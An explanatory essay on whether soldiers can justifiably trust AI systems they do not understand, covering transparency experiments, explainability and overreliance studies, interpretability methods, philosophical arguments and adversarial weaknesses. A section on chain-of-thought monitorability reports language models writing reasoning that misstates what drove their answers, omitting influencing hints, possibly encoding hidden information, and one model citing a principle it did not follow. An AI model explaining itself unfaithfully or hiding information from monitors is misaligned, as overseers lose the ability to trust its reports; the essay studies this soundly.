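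The convoy experiments, however, may have understated the drawbacks of showing reasons. Once participants acknowledged a recommendation from RoboLeader, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read the reason without missing anything in the camera pictures. A soldier in a moving vehicle gets no such pause and might skip a message that the participants had time to think about. In the second experiment, which had the longer messages, participants who saw reasons took about 12.5 seconds to decide, compared with 10.9 seconds for those who saw only the recommendation. This difference was not statistically clear, but an extra second or two could matter to an operator under attack.

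*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, covered five studies of transparency. Showing the machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding further information made it worse. These displays did not seem to affect workload or response time.

The results for trust were inconsistent, particularly when displays showed uncertainty. Bhaskara reports that in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In Selkowitz and colleagues' study, by contrast, showing reasoning raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. That study was the only one of the five to measure situation awareness. Showing reasoning and predictions improved it, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed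 uncertainty.

An operator still needs to know when a machine is unsure, even if that information is hard to take in or doesn't raise her trust. These results are better read as a warning about how designers present uncertainty than as a reason to hide it. A message such as "Strength of the bridge uncertain" is useful only if the operator knows whether to send someone to inspect the bridge or choose another road.

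The review adds less independent support than its count of five suggests, because it includes the experiment by Mercado and colleagues and several by Wright's team. Jessie Chen, the three-level model's lead author, also co-authored every experiment described so far in this section. The findings could still be right, but they would be more convincing if unconnected laboratories had repeated them with trained soldiers.

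### Ninety studies of explainability and trust

Outside the armed forces, researchers have run many more studies of whether people trust AI that comes with explanations. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 90 of these studies, selected from 1,305 results in a search of three databases for work from 2017 to 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

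Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. Here, about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with variation in explainability. If both follow bell curves, about 56% of people whose system was more explainable than average would have above-average trust, compared with about 44% of the rest. The relationship exists, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular soldier will trust her robot.

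The studies behind the average also differ widely. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is due to chance. Their estimate of the spread of true correlations implies that most would lie between about zero and nearly 0.4. Explainability may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings, while in others the link may be twice as strong as the average. A designer would want to know which settings are which, but the pooled figure doesn't distinguish between them.

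The paper's description of its evidence also has problems. Atf and Lewis present their work as drawing on quantitative data and write that they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistics. Yet they write that 30 of the 90 studies used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Some of those 30 may have reported usable statistics as well, but the paper does not explain how they yielded a correlation. It also calls the same result, 0.20, "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, though it is weak by the paper's own scale.

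Even a flawless pooled correlation can't show what caused people's trust, a limit it shares with the surveys that compare people with different amounts of knowledge. It also can't show whether the trust was deserved. In the first convoy experiment, adding a reason lowered average trust but improved people's choices. In a study that measured only trust, a result like that would count against explanations.

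Atf and Lewis recognise this difficulty and quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues' argument that interpretable models may produce distrust as well as trust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them." On that view, explanations could work perfectly and still have almost no average effect on trust across a mixture of sound and faulty systems.

### Explanations and overreliance

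*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how teams in the programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, assessed whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and performance. One of these can improve without the others, because a user may understand an explanation perfectly and still make the wrong choice.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. If an army asked its soldiers which display they preferred, they would therefore probably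 choose one with explanations, whether or not the explanations helped them.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. People relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies.

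In this experiment, an explanation alone made an answer more persuasive, while a source or a contradiction gave people grounds for doubting it. The convoy supervisors also had grounds for doubt, since they could compare RoboLeader's reason with the commander's messages. This may be why a short reason reduced overreliance among the supervisors, while a language model's explanations increased it among people in this experiment. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this comparison directly.

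Experiments with mazes support the idea that ease of checking matters. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. If checking took nearly as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check. Paying them more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people sometimes overrelied on the AI to save effort.

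Suppose a soldier's robot labels vehicles ahead of a patrol and shows her the line "outline matched a military truck, distance 400 metres". How useful this is depends on whether she can check it. In clear air, she might see that the vehicle is nearly twice that far away and realise that the laser reading is wrong. In thick dust, she can't see the vehicle well enough to judge, and the same line could make a bad label look better supported than it is. If the display also warned her that dust was affecting the laser, she would have a reason to wait or send someone to look.

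## Can operators understand a system whose behaviour was learned from data?

The line "outline matched a military truck, distance 400 metres" correctly describes what the patrol robot's recognition aid does as long as the aid uses its stored library. A neural network trained on labelled photographs might recognise vehicles more accurately than the library does, but nobody would have programmed it to compare outlines, and even the designers could not be sure that it did.

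### Rules that people can read

The robot's steering could stay as it was. It follows a short rule. The robot drives towards the next waypoint, a position on a map, and heads for the one after once the satellite receiver places it within five metres. An operator who has read this rule can work out how a faulty receiver would affect the robot's path. If the receiver places the robot 30 metres north of its true position, the robot will pass 30 metres south of every waypoint.

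*Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), a study of AI in military operations, traces the contrast between rule-based software and machine learning to the early days of computing. Programmers write the rules for rule-based software, which works well in settings with clear limits, such as chess. Machine-learning software finds patterns in data, which suits tasks like recognising a lorry, which people do easily but can't reduce to instructions. A large rule-based program can be hard to follow too, but an engineer can usually find the rule that produced a particular action.

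### How training sets the weights

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. A picture of 128 by 128 points has 16,384 of them. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple mathematical function to the totals. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

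The weights often start out random, so the first labels are little better than guesses. Training then repeats four steps, usually many thousands of times:

1. The software runs the network on some photographs that people have already labelled.
2. It calculates an error, which is large when the correct labels get low scores.
3. For each weight, it works out how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly.
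4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

In the simplest version, the new weight equals the old weight minus the slope times a small step size. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48.

None of these steps includes a description of turrets or tracks. If most of the tanks in the photographs stand on sand, training may adjust the weights so that the network responds to sand, because this helps to reduce the error. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

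Anyone with the finished file can look up the weight of 0.48, but the number means little alone, because its effect on the label depends on millions of other weights. The network's individual units are often no easier to interpret. Many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people, so a unit that reacts to gun barrels might also react to fence posts. Two networks can also give the same answers by different computations, as Barez and colleagues point out, so no one can tell from correct answers alone how a network reached them.

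Opacity is therefore different from secrecy. A manufacturer could hand over every weight and the operator would still have no rule to reason with.

### What people can still know

People know a good deal about a system even when it contains an opaque network. The table uses the patrol robot to show who could know each fact and what an operator might predict if they told her.

| What there is to know | Who could know it | What it lets the operator predict |
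|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Designers, technicians, the operator | A daylight camera can't detect engine heat, so a warm engine won't affect the label |
| Architecture, including the list of labels | Designers | If the list has no "unknown", a new type of vehicle will get the name of a familiar one |
| Training data | The developer's data team | Errors are more likely in weather, terrain or viewing angles that the data lacked |
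| Objective, the error that training reduced | Designers | If all mistakes counted equally, the aid will not be especially cautious about calling a family car military |
| Test record | Testers | How often the label will be right in conditions like those of the tests |
| Inner features | Interpretability specialists, in part | Which cue might mislead the aid somewhere nobody has tested it |

Only the last row requires anyone to interpret the weights. Training data can be particularly informative, as *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) showed with networks that identify vehicles in radar images. The experiment used ATRNet-STAR, a public collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, and varied how steeply the radar pointed down at them. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30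 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more angles didn't help if the total number of training images stayed the same.

Uneven training data caused a less obvious problem. Networks trained only on images at 15 degrees identified 22% of vehicles correctly at 60 degrees. Shaya then gave the networks training images of 30 vehicle types at both angles and of the other ten types at 15 degrees only. Accuracy on those ten types at 60 degrees fell to 9%, and the networks mistook the vehicle for one of the other 30 types in about 90% of the images. They identified the 30 types correctly 69% of the time at 60 degrees, so an operator might well have thought the system worked tolerably at that angle.

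Shaya suggests having the system compare the radar's current angle with the nearest angle in the reference data for each vehicle the image might show. If the gap is large, the system refers the image to a human analyst. Applying this rule doesn't require understanding the weights. Knowledge of the training data is not quite mechanical understanding, because the training images are not part of the finished machine. But like mechanical understanding, it can warn an operator about conditions that the testers never tried.

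### Which parts of the picture count

To find out what a network responds to, researchers often begin with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image classifier, one method calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the score for the label the network chose. The result is a map of the image with the influential pixels highlighted.

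Another kind uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a network's score for "tank" is 0 when both the vehicle and the background are hidden, 6 with the vehicle alone, 4 with the background alone and 8 with both. The vehicle raises the score by 6 if it is revealed first and by 4 if it is revealed after the background, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The background adds 4 or 2, for an average of 3. The vehicle therefore gets 62.5% of the credit and the background 37.5%.

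In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology made this calculation for eight networks with between 300,000 and 28 million adjustable numbers each. They used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of vehicle, most of them military, and divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. The ground received between 27% and 50% of the credit, depending on the network.

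The network that relied most on the ground where the vehicles were parked also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, with the vehicle itself contributing only 27% to its classifications. An army that chose among the eight networks by test score would have picked this one. The test images couldn't reveal its reliance on the ground because they were taken on grassland similar to that in the training images.

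Attributions need careful interpretation. The Shapley calculation depends on what researchers substitute for a hidden region, and Li and colleagues used faint random noise. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same output, and that some methods' explanations barely change when the network's weights change. Even a reliable attribution map only locates the influential region. It might highlight a tank's turret without showing whether the network responds to the turret's shape, its brightness or a painted number.

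### Features and circuits

Researchers use mechanistic interpretability to try to find out what a network computes from the regions of a picture that matter. As the network turns a picture into a label, it produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes these activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature, for example "caterpillar tracks", by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can then suppress the feature and see whether the score for "tank" falls. If it doesn't, the name may be accurate, but the feature may play no part in recognising tanks.

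*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a way to study how features affect one another. The method replaces some parts of a language model with more interpretable parts trained to imitate them. It then produces a graph of the features that were active on one piece of text, with links showing how strongly each feature influenced later ones. A similar graph for a vehicle recogniser might show "sand" and "long barrel" both feeding into "tank". That graph would explain only one label, so specialists would have to compare many graphs before they could state a general rule.

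These methods have advanced quickly, but mostly on language models. Circuit research began with convolutional networks, a common type of image recogniser, yet Barez and colleagues found few large studies of features and circuits in modern versions of them. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to a model that generates images, and tests the resulting graphs by switching off features in the original model. Generating a picture of a tank is a different task from recognising one, so the method might need more work before it could help the patrol robot's designers.

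The computing time and labour required are another limit. Training the replacement parts for a language model with nine billion adjustable numbers can take thousands of hours of processor time. Many vehicle recognisers are hundreds of times smaller, so computing power may be less of an obstacle for them than the shortage of research. People also have to name the features, which is laborious, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models do it.

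A newer technique produces text directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain information about them. This check is useful, but it does not prove that the description explains how the model used those activations.

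It is also hard to tell whether a circuit is the right one. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also describe one team's explanation of how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second team found it incomplete and offered another, and a third team found both incomplete. If researchers needed three attempts to explain small networks with a well-defined mathematical task, a first explanation of a vehicle recogniser deserves some caution.

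Even the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits can mislead them. To score a circuit, they usually replace the signals from the rest of the network, for example with signals recorded on a different input, and check whether the circuit still produces the original outputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, the circuit with the better score on a standard measure was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new inputs.

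This probably happens because replacing signals puts the circuit in unnatural conditions, which affect some circuits more than others. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. However, their measure of which circuit was better also involved replacing signals, so the error rates compare two imperfect tests and do not measure distance from the true mechanism.

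The main danger for a military user is a report that gives unwarranted reassurance. An engineer might say that she found no feature for terrain in the patrol robot's network without mentioning that she examined less than half of it. Barez and colleagues recommend that engineers report how much of the network they searched.

None of the feature or circuit research described here examined a fielded military system. Li and colleagues' attributions on public radar images come closest. Armed forces and their contractors may have done more in secret, but that work can help operators only if someone turns it into advice they can use.

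### A model's account of its own reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but operators can't assume that this reasoning matches the model's computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the two can differ. The answer may be fixed before the model starts writing, so that the text only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, although the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader can't see.

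Each problem needs a different test. To detect justification after the fact, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues (not the Chen of the Army display research), in which reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

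Davies and Bearman report that no leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reasons less faithfully than an earlier model in some scenarios.

A model's explanations of its answers can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients had heart disease. Other models received a tested model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model that wrote them. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting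 models to the wrong prediction.

One misleading explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

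Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This tests behavioural understanding, so an explanation could pass without describing the model's computation. Being able to predict behaviour would be enough for many operators. However, the observers in the study were other AI models, and the cases came from medical and business records, among other data, so the results may not apply to human operators of military systems.

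A vehicle recogniser normally produces no written reasoning. Its designers could attach a language model to explain its labels, but that model would be describing a different network from the outside. In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from an outside model were less helpful than a model's own, even when the outside model was stronger.

### Predictable or understandable

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes two qualities that people often demand together of military AI. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for reasons they can make sense of.

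A neural network that identifies vehicle types at a depot gate could be predictable without being understandable. Its camera never moves, the lighting is constant and the same ten types of lorry pass every day. If the network has been right 999 times in 1,000 for a year, the guard can predict tomorrow's labels very well, even if no one knows which features the network uses.

A robot that at every junction takes the road with the fewest vehicles would be understandable but not predictable. A recruit could learn the rule in a few seconds and afterwards explain every turn the robot had made. But she couldn't say where it would be in an hour, because that would depend on the traffic.

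Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, argues that a system is not predictable to people who do not understand it well enough. The depot guard shows that this isn't always true, at least while nothing changes. But if the depot resurfaces its yard, last year's record may no longer apply, and the guard cannot work out whether the new surface matters. Article 36's argument is therefore much stronger for a weapon that must work in places where nobody has tested it.

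### A recogniser that depends on the terrain

Shaya's radar experiments show how a specialist could discover such a dependence. Shaya first blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on what was left. The network identified 63% of the missing vehicles from their surroundings, whereas guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time. The background therefore contains clues, but this result does not show whether a network trained on complete images uses them.

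In the second step, Shaya changed the scenery. A network trained on complete images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, correctly identified 97% of vehicles in other images from those scenes, but only 23% in images from a factory area, a city and woodland. A network trained and tested on the vehicles alone, with the background blanked out, correctly identified 31% in the new places, so the background was reducing accuracy there.

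Even so, removing the background recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points that the first network had lost. An engineer who heard only that "the recogniser depends on the background" might crop the images and consider the problem solved, even though more than two labels in three would still be wrong. A network prepared with about 180,000 radar images didn't solve the problem either, as it was right only 17% of the time in the new scenes. When the vehicle was blanked out in the ordinary tests, this network labelled even more images correctly from the background alone than the first network did.

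The specialist could do all this without interpreting any weights, but needed control over the images, knowledge of where the training data came from and a test in unfamiliar places. An operator of the network trained on complete images would need one sentence: "Anywhere except on sandstone or bare soil, more than three in four labels are wrong, so identify the vehicle some other way."

Knowing the reason behind the sentence could help the operator with cases the sentence doesn't settle, such as a lorry parked on bare soil beside a factory wall. If she knows that the surroundings can affect the label, she has grounds to doubt it in that case too. The designers would have to repeat the tests each time they retrained the network, because its labels might then depend on something else.

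## Can trust be justified without understanding?

An operator can have good reason to doubt a recogniser that she doesn't understand if a specialist has tested it and warned her. Philosophers disagree about whether tests and experience can also give her good reason to trust a machine whose inner workings nobody can follow.

### Dogs and their handlers

Wood argues that trust can be justified without understanding. People trust one another without seeing into one another's minds, and soldiers trust working dogs that may disobey them. Long familiarity and a record of good behaviour support that trust. An opaque machine can also have a good record, and its operator can become familiar with it, so she can have grounds for trusting it.

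Wood imagines a targeting system that has built a record in testing. It does its job in a great many conditions and holds back whenever targets are unclear or the likely harm to civilians is high. He thinks people could reasonably call such a system capable, reliable and even ethical without knowing how it reaches its decisions. Those are three of the four qualities that Malle and Ullman found in people's idea of trust. Wood doubts that a machine could have the fourth, sincerity.

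To explain familiarity, Wood compares two Labradors, one that retrieves game for hunters and one that guides a blind person. Both will fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog runs straight for it, while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. Somebody who has watched a dog's training knows which behaviour to expect. Wood therefore wants armed forces to treat operators as handlers. Operators would be present while developers train the AI, find out what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. After a mission they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

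Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. This shows that people can trust without technical knowledge, but not that their trust is well placed, since an owner can be certain that her dog never bites and be wrong. Wood concedes part of this in a footnote. He writes that familiarity alone may not let owners predict what an animal will do, and that prediction needs at least some technical knowledge, though owners can still sense when something is "off".

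This concession brings Wood's position closer to his opponents' than it sounds when he concludes that the key is familiarity and not transparency. His handler knows the machine's training data, its history of errors and its repairs, and lacks only an account of how it turns inputs into outputs. Her example is an argument against requiring full mechanical understanding, but it does not support giving a soldier an unfamiliar machine with a one-page guide.

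The comparison with people and dogs is also limited because machines fail for different reasons. A soldier can guess that a comrade who hasn't slept for two days will be slow, because he knows what tiredness is like, and he can see fear in a dog. Machines fail because of things like bad training data or enemy jamming, and Wood accepts that handlers would have to look for different cues. A handler's gut feeling about a machine therefore has to come entirely from experience with it.

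Long experience can produce attachment as well as knowledge. Wood repeats news reports of one bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a damaged robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Armies buy such robots partly so that soldiers don't have to take those risks. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a piece of software and loading it into whichever vehicle goes out, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

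### Reliable processes

Scientists face a similar problem with computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person who can't access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Most simulations are opaque to everyone, because they take more steps than anyone has the time and memory to check. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results.

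Their argument adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one is a sign that tomorrow's will be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They think the approach could extend to other uses of computers if suitable checks exist. The last column applies it to the patrol robot's recognition aid.

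| Evidence | For a simulation | For the recognition aid |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements | The software meets its specification, and its labels match vehicles of known type |
| Robustness analysis | Differently built models give the same result | Differently built recognisers give the same label |
| History of successes and failures | Similar techniques have worked before | This aid and similar ones have worked on earlier patrols |
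| Expert knowledge | Specialists find the assumptions and results plausible | Engineers find the design and error rates plausible |

The four differ in strength. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge by itself rather weak, because experts can be idiosyncratic, and put more weight on verification and validation. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other represented linked populations, yet they agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. (They agreed less well on its size, which differed by 5% to 10%.)

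Agreement of this kind could mislead an army. Li and colleagues' eight radar networks all learned from the same collection of images, and all relied partly on the ground around the vehicle. When recognisers share a flaw like this, their agreement could result from the flaw as easily as from a correct identification.

Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek let a scientist rely on a simulation without understanding how it works, but if she says that a certain check makes it reliable, they require her to give reasons for trusting the check. Those reasons may need reasons of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. For a military system, the operator can rely on the testers, provided that the testers can defend their tests.

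### Between knowing and not knowing

The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that trust always involves some ignorance. In *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906), he placed trust between knowing another person and not knowing him, because someone who knew everything about the other person would have no need to trust him, and someone who knew nothing would be unable to.

If Simmel is right, it makes no sense to demand complete understanding before trust, because an operator who had it would no longer be trusting. This doesn't settle how much she should know, but his examples suggest that it depends on what she is putting at risk. A merchant who sells grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. If he takes the buyer on as a business partner, he has to know the man's morals, temperament and daring. An operator who uses the recognition aid for an hour, with the picture in front of her,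 is more like the merchant selling grain, while a commander who sends a weapon out of radio contact for a day is more like the merchant taking on a partner.

Simmel was writing about people, and complete knowledge of a machine would leave more uncertainty than his remark implies. An engineer who understood every part of the patrol robot still wouldn't know what was round the next bend. In *The Nature of Trust*, Möllering (2001) highlights another element of Simmel's account, a kind of faith that carries people beyond their evidence. That may be how people trust, but an armed force deciding whether to rely on a weapon has good reason to depend on such faith as little as possible.

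### Equipment and comrades

Roff and Danks (2018) give the main opposing case in *Trust but Verify*. They distinguish trust based only on predictability or reliability from a deeper, interpersonal trust based on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. A soldier needs only thin trust in his rifle because he uses it in known ways, but he needs thick trust in the soldier beside him. Battle keeps producing situations that no training covered, and he can anticipate what she will do in them only if he knows what she cares about.

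Roff and Danks argue that autonomous weapons fit neither kind of trust well. They mean machines, probably of the near future, that select and engage targets, respond to changes in their surroundings and make their own plans. Such a machine may do something new even in a familiar place, which undermines thin trust. It has no human beliefs or desires, so soldiers can't easily form thick trust either. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy brings less trust.

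In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a person who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person doesn't know in advance how the robot will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. Danks says the person has to understand what the robot prioritises to judge whether it will do the right thing somewhere new.

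This does not require mechanical understanding. A soldier trusts his comrade without knowing anything about the comrade's neurons, and he could know a weapon's priorities without knowing how its software represents them. The two sides mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether reliability can be enough to justify trust without knowledge of priorities.

Trust can sometimes be justified without understanding, because an operator may be able to predict a machine's limits but not its actions. She might not know which route a search drone will take but have excellent evidence that it never leaves the area she has marked. Thin trust in that limit would be justified, and it might be all she needs. But she can't use a boundary on a map to predict whom a robot will classify as hostile.

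Roff and Danks propose three remedies and suggest that all of them may be necessary. A specialist handler could work with the machine, as handlers do with animals. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. Roff and Danks reject Wood's starting point but share one of his recommendations.

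### Conditions unlike the tests

A good record supports trust only in conditions like those that produced it. Suppose the recognition aid labels 300 vehicles in clear air without a mistake. If the trials were independent, an aid with an error rate of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of doing this, so testers can be fairly confident that the aid's error rate in clear air is below 1%. Now suppose that a fifth of the patrol takes place in fog, where nobody has tested the aid and every label might be wrong. Testers can then be fairly confident only that its overall error rate is below about 21% (0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 100%), and further trials in clear air could not bring that limit below 20%.

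Autonomous systems cannot be tested in every situation they might face. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, explain that these systems are most valuable in uncertain surroundings, where they are supposed to respond to events that nobody anticipated. They also quote the US Defense Science Board's warning that exhaustive tests would be prohibitively expensive. They favour testing the system in increasingly difficult scenarios to see whether it keeps to its governing principles, and mention designs in which the system checks its own behaviour against fixed limits while it runs.

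Wood's side replies that armed forces should restrict the machine's use. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* holds that unreliability affects how, when and where armed forces may use a weapon but does not justify a blanket conclusion about such weapons. For example, an aid that nobody has tested in fog can still be trustworthy in clear air.

The reply works if somebody can recognize when conditions have changed in a way that matters. Fog is an obvious change, but a change of scenery is much less obvious, even though it ruined the accuracy of one of Shaya's radar networks. Someone who knew only that network's test score would have had no reason to think the surroundings mattered. Durán and Formanek's principle covers "similar" situations, and which situations are similar depends on what the machine responds to. The argument from reliability therefore still needs understanding at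 one step, because somebody has to judge which new conditions count as similar.

### An enemy who looks for weaknesses

An enemy, unlike the weather, can deliberately create the conditions in which a machine fails. Suppose a recogniser mislabels every tank with a certain paint pattern but makes no other mistakes. If one in 1,000 tanks in the tests has the pattern, the recogniser's test accuracy is 99.9%. An enemy who discovers the flaw can paint the pattern on all their tanks, reducing accuracy on those tanks to zero without any change to the software.

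Danks calls this passive hacking. His example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which many driverless cars' vision systems read as a speed limit sign. He expects every weapon to have weaknesses of this sort, and says the practical aim is to make those weaknesses so hard to exploit that the enemy doesn't find it worth the effort.

Wood's handlers would look for such weaknesses first, since he wants them to try to outwit the machine during training. A record that includes determined attempts to fool the system is much better evidence than one from ordinary trials, but it goes out of date sooner because the enemy keeps trying after the tests end. The comparison with dogs is least helpful here, because a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool them all, while meat that distracts one guard dog may not distract another. Wood also warns that a mistake can spread across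 a network of machines.

Mechanical understanding would help but would not solve the problem. Designers who know that the aid compares outlines can guess that the enemy will try to disguise outlines, and can prepare for this. But an enemy can still exploit a well-understood machine. For example, smoke will confuse the laser even if everyone on the patrol knows why it does.

### Responsibility for harm

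Critics fear that if an opaque weapon destroys a bus full of civilians, there will be a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is properly to blame because nobody could have foreseen the error. Wood replies that a dog handler answers for what the dog does, since allowing for its mistakes is part of deciding when to take off the muzzle. The machine's handler would likewise answer for releasing it, and would have to halt even a strike ordered by an officer if she judged that using the machine would be too dangerous for civilians. Danks agrees that Western armed forces would hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible, and thinks this gives them a strong reason not to use weapons they don't really trust.

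This settles who has to answer for the harm, but blaming the handler may still be unfair. If the test report listed crowded roads as a place where the weapon fails and she released it on one, she deserves blame, even if she didn't know why it fails there. If the testers concealed the failures, the blame is mainly theirs. And if competent people searched hard for flaws and missed one, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as when a rifle bursts because of a crack that no inspection could have found.

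The analogy with the rifle is limited because investigators can examine the metal and explain the crack, but they may never learn why an opaque weapon struck the bus. Without that explanation, they can't tell whether the other copies will do the same. Wood acknowledges that opacity makes it harder to assess an operation afterwards. This is a reason for somebody in the armed forces to understand the weapon, even if the handler's trust was justified when she released it.

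### Trust from experience

Fighter pilots provide some of the best evidence about how people come to trust a machine through use. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground and steers it away. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust in it depended on things they could observe. The system rarely activated when they didn't need it, it manoeuvred much as a pilot would, and they saw in training that it was reliable.

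Other studies of the system suggest the same. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, report that the system's fit with pilots' culture and mission supported test pilots' trust. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and their use of it. These findings do not prove that understanding was irrelevant, especially since test pilots tend to know a lot about their aircraft. The system is also easy to trust because it performs a single task and a pilot can see immediately whether it has worked.

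In interviews about two future systems, 166 Air Force fighter pilots had more doubts about the one with wider powers. They had been given a written description of each. One would prevent collisions between aircraft, and the other was a robotic wingman that would fly itself under a pilot's command. When asked for the biggest barrier to trusting the collision-avoidance system, pilots mostly mentioned performance, and many feared that it would interfere when they wanted to fly close to another jet. For the wingman, they also mentioned extra workload, the absence of a human decision-maker and doubts about whether it could adapt to new circumstances. The contrast resembles Roff and Danks's distinction between equipment and comrades, although the pilots were judging a wingman they had never flown with.

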